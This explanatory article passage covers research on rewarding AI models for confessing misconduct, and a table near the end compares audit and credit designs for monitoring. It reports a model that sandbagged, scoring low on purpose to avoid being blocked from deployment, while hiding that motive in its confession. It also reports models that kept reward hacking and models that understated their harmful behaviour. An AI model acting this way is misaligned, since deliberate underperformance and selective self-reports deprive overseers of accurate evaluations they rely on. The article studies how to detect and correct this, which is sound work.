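In follow-up tests by Barak and colleagues, training made models much more likely to admit their misconduct. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, where confessions appeared to get worse with training. In this test, models did badly because they had read that a high score would prevent their deployment. Most of the apparent failures were partly honest confessions. The model admitted giving wrong answers but left out what the developer most needs to know, that it was trying to keep its score down.

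The blogger abhishuoza reproduced the main effect on a small scale with an 8-billion-parameter model, which kept hacking while its confessions became more honest. The model stayed honest even when instructions discouraged honesty, except under an explicit jailbreak, but its honesty depended heavily on whether it could check its own work. OpenAI also found that most missed confessions came from confusion or unnoticed errors, and rewarding honesty does little about mistakes the model doesn't know it made.

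Feng and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model 20 times with a reward that covered only the task. The resulting models had similar ability, solving between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but they admitted anywhere from 26 to 90 percent of their failures. On average they admitted 63 percent, close to the 68 percent before training, so reporting had become unpredictable but not much rarer overall. Smaller experiments with some other model families did not show such a large spread.

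Part of the problem is that one score covers the whole answer. When other answers to the same puzzle succeed, training discourages a failed answer's admission of failure along with its mistake. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the words of the report from this effect raised the admission rate by 19 percentage points on average. Larger tests did not show that shielding made the runs more alike, so the effect doesn't explain most of the variation between them.

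Feng and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model on failed answers. This halved the variation between runs of the small model but made it somewhat worse at the puzzles. Rewarding the reports directly is simpler if the developer can score them, but it has to begin while the model still reports some failures, because in their coding experiments a reward could not bring back reports that had disappeared.

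Asking a model in general terms how it would behave gives much worse results. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour from abstract descriptions of a situation, and their predictions had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04). They also understated their harmful behaviour by an average of 19 percentage points, and by 42 on one benchmark. Most of this understatement disappeared when the question was about AI assistants in general. Confessing is easier because the answer the model just wrote is in its context.

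Clean confessions, which report that nothing went wrong, remain the hardest to verify. In a discussion of *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, one participant objects that they are as hard to check as the original work. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may honestly answer the questions it gets without revealing a problem nobody asked about. Random audits would show how often clean confessions are false, provided the auditors can recognise what the model left out.

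### How the designs compare

The designs can work together. For example, a developer could use random audits to measure a monitor's recall while also rewarding honest confessions.

| Design | What it pays for | What it assumes about monitoring | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Default credit with random audits** | The absence of a detected violation, with an estimate of how many go undetected | Auditors can examine any case and recognise any violation | Uneven sampling or outdated tests distort the estimate |
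| **Scaled penalties** | The absence of a violation in the cases audited | The audit rate is known and auditors rarely make mistakes | The penalty reaches a cap or ruins someone who complied |
| **Verified credit** | Conduct that a checker approved | Checks are affordable and the checker is hard to mislead | Effort goes into convincing the checker |
| **Delayed or revocable credit** | A record that is still clean when the credit becomes final | Later monitors catch what earlier ones missed | The evidence arrives after release or after the training update |
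| **Smaller deductions for self-reports** | Admitting a violation before anyone detects it | Silence carries a real risk of detection | Violators stay silent when detection is rare |
| **Separately rewarded confessions** | An accurate account of what the model did | The grader accepts honest reports more often than false ones | Hacks keep their task reward, and clean reports are hard to verify |
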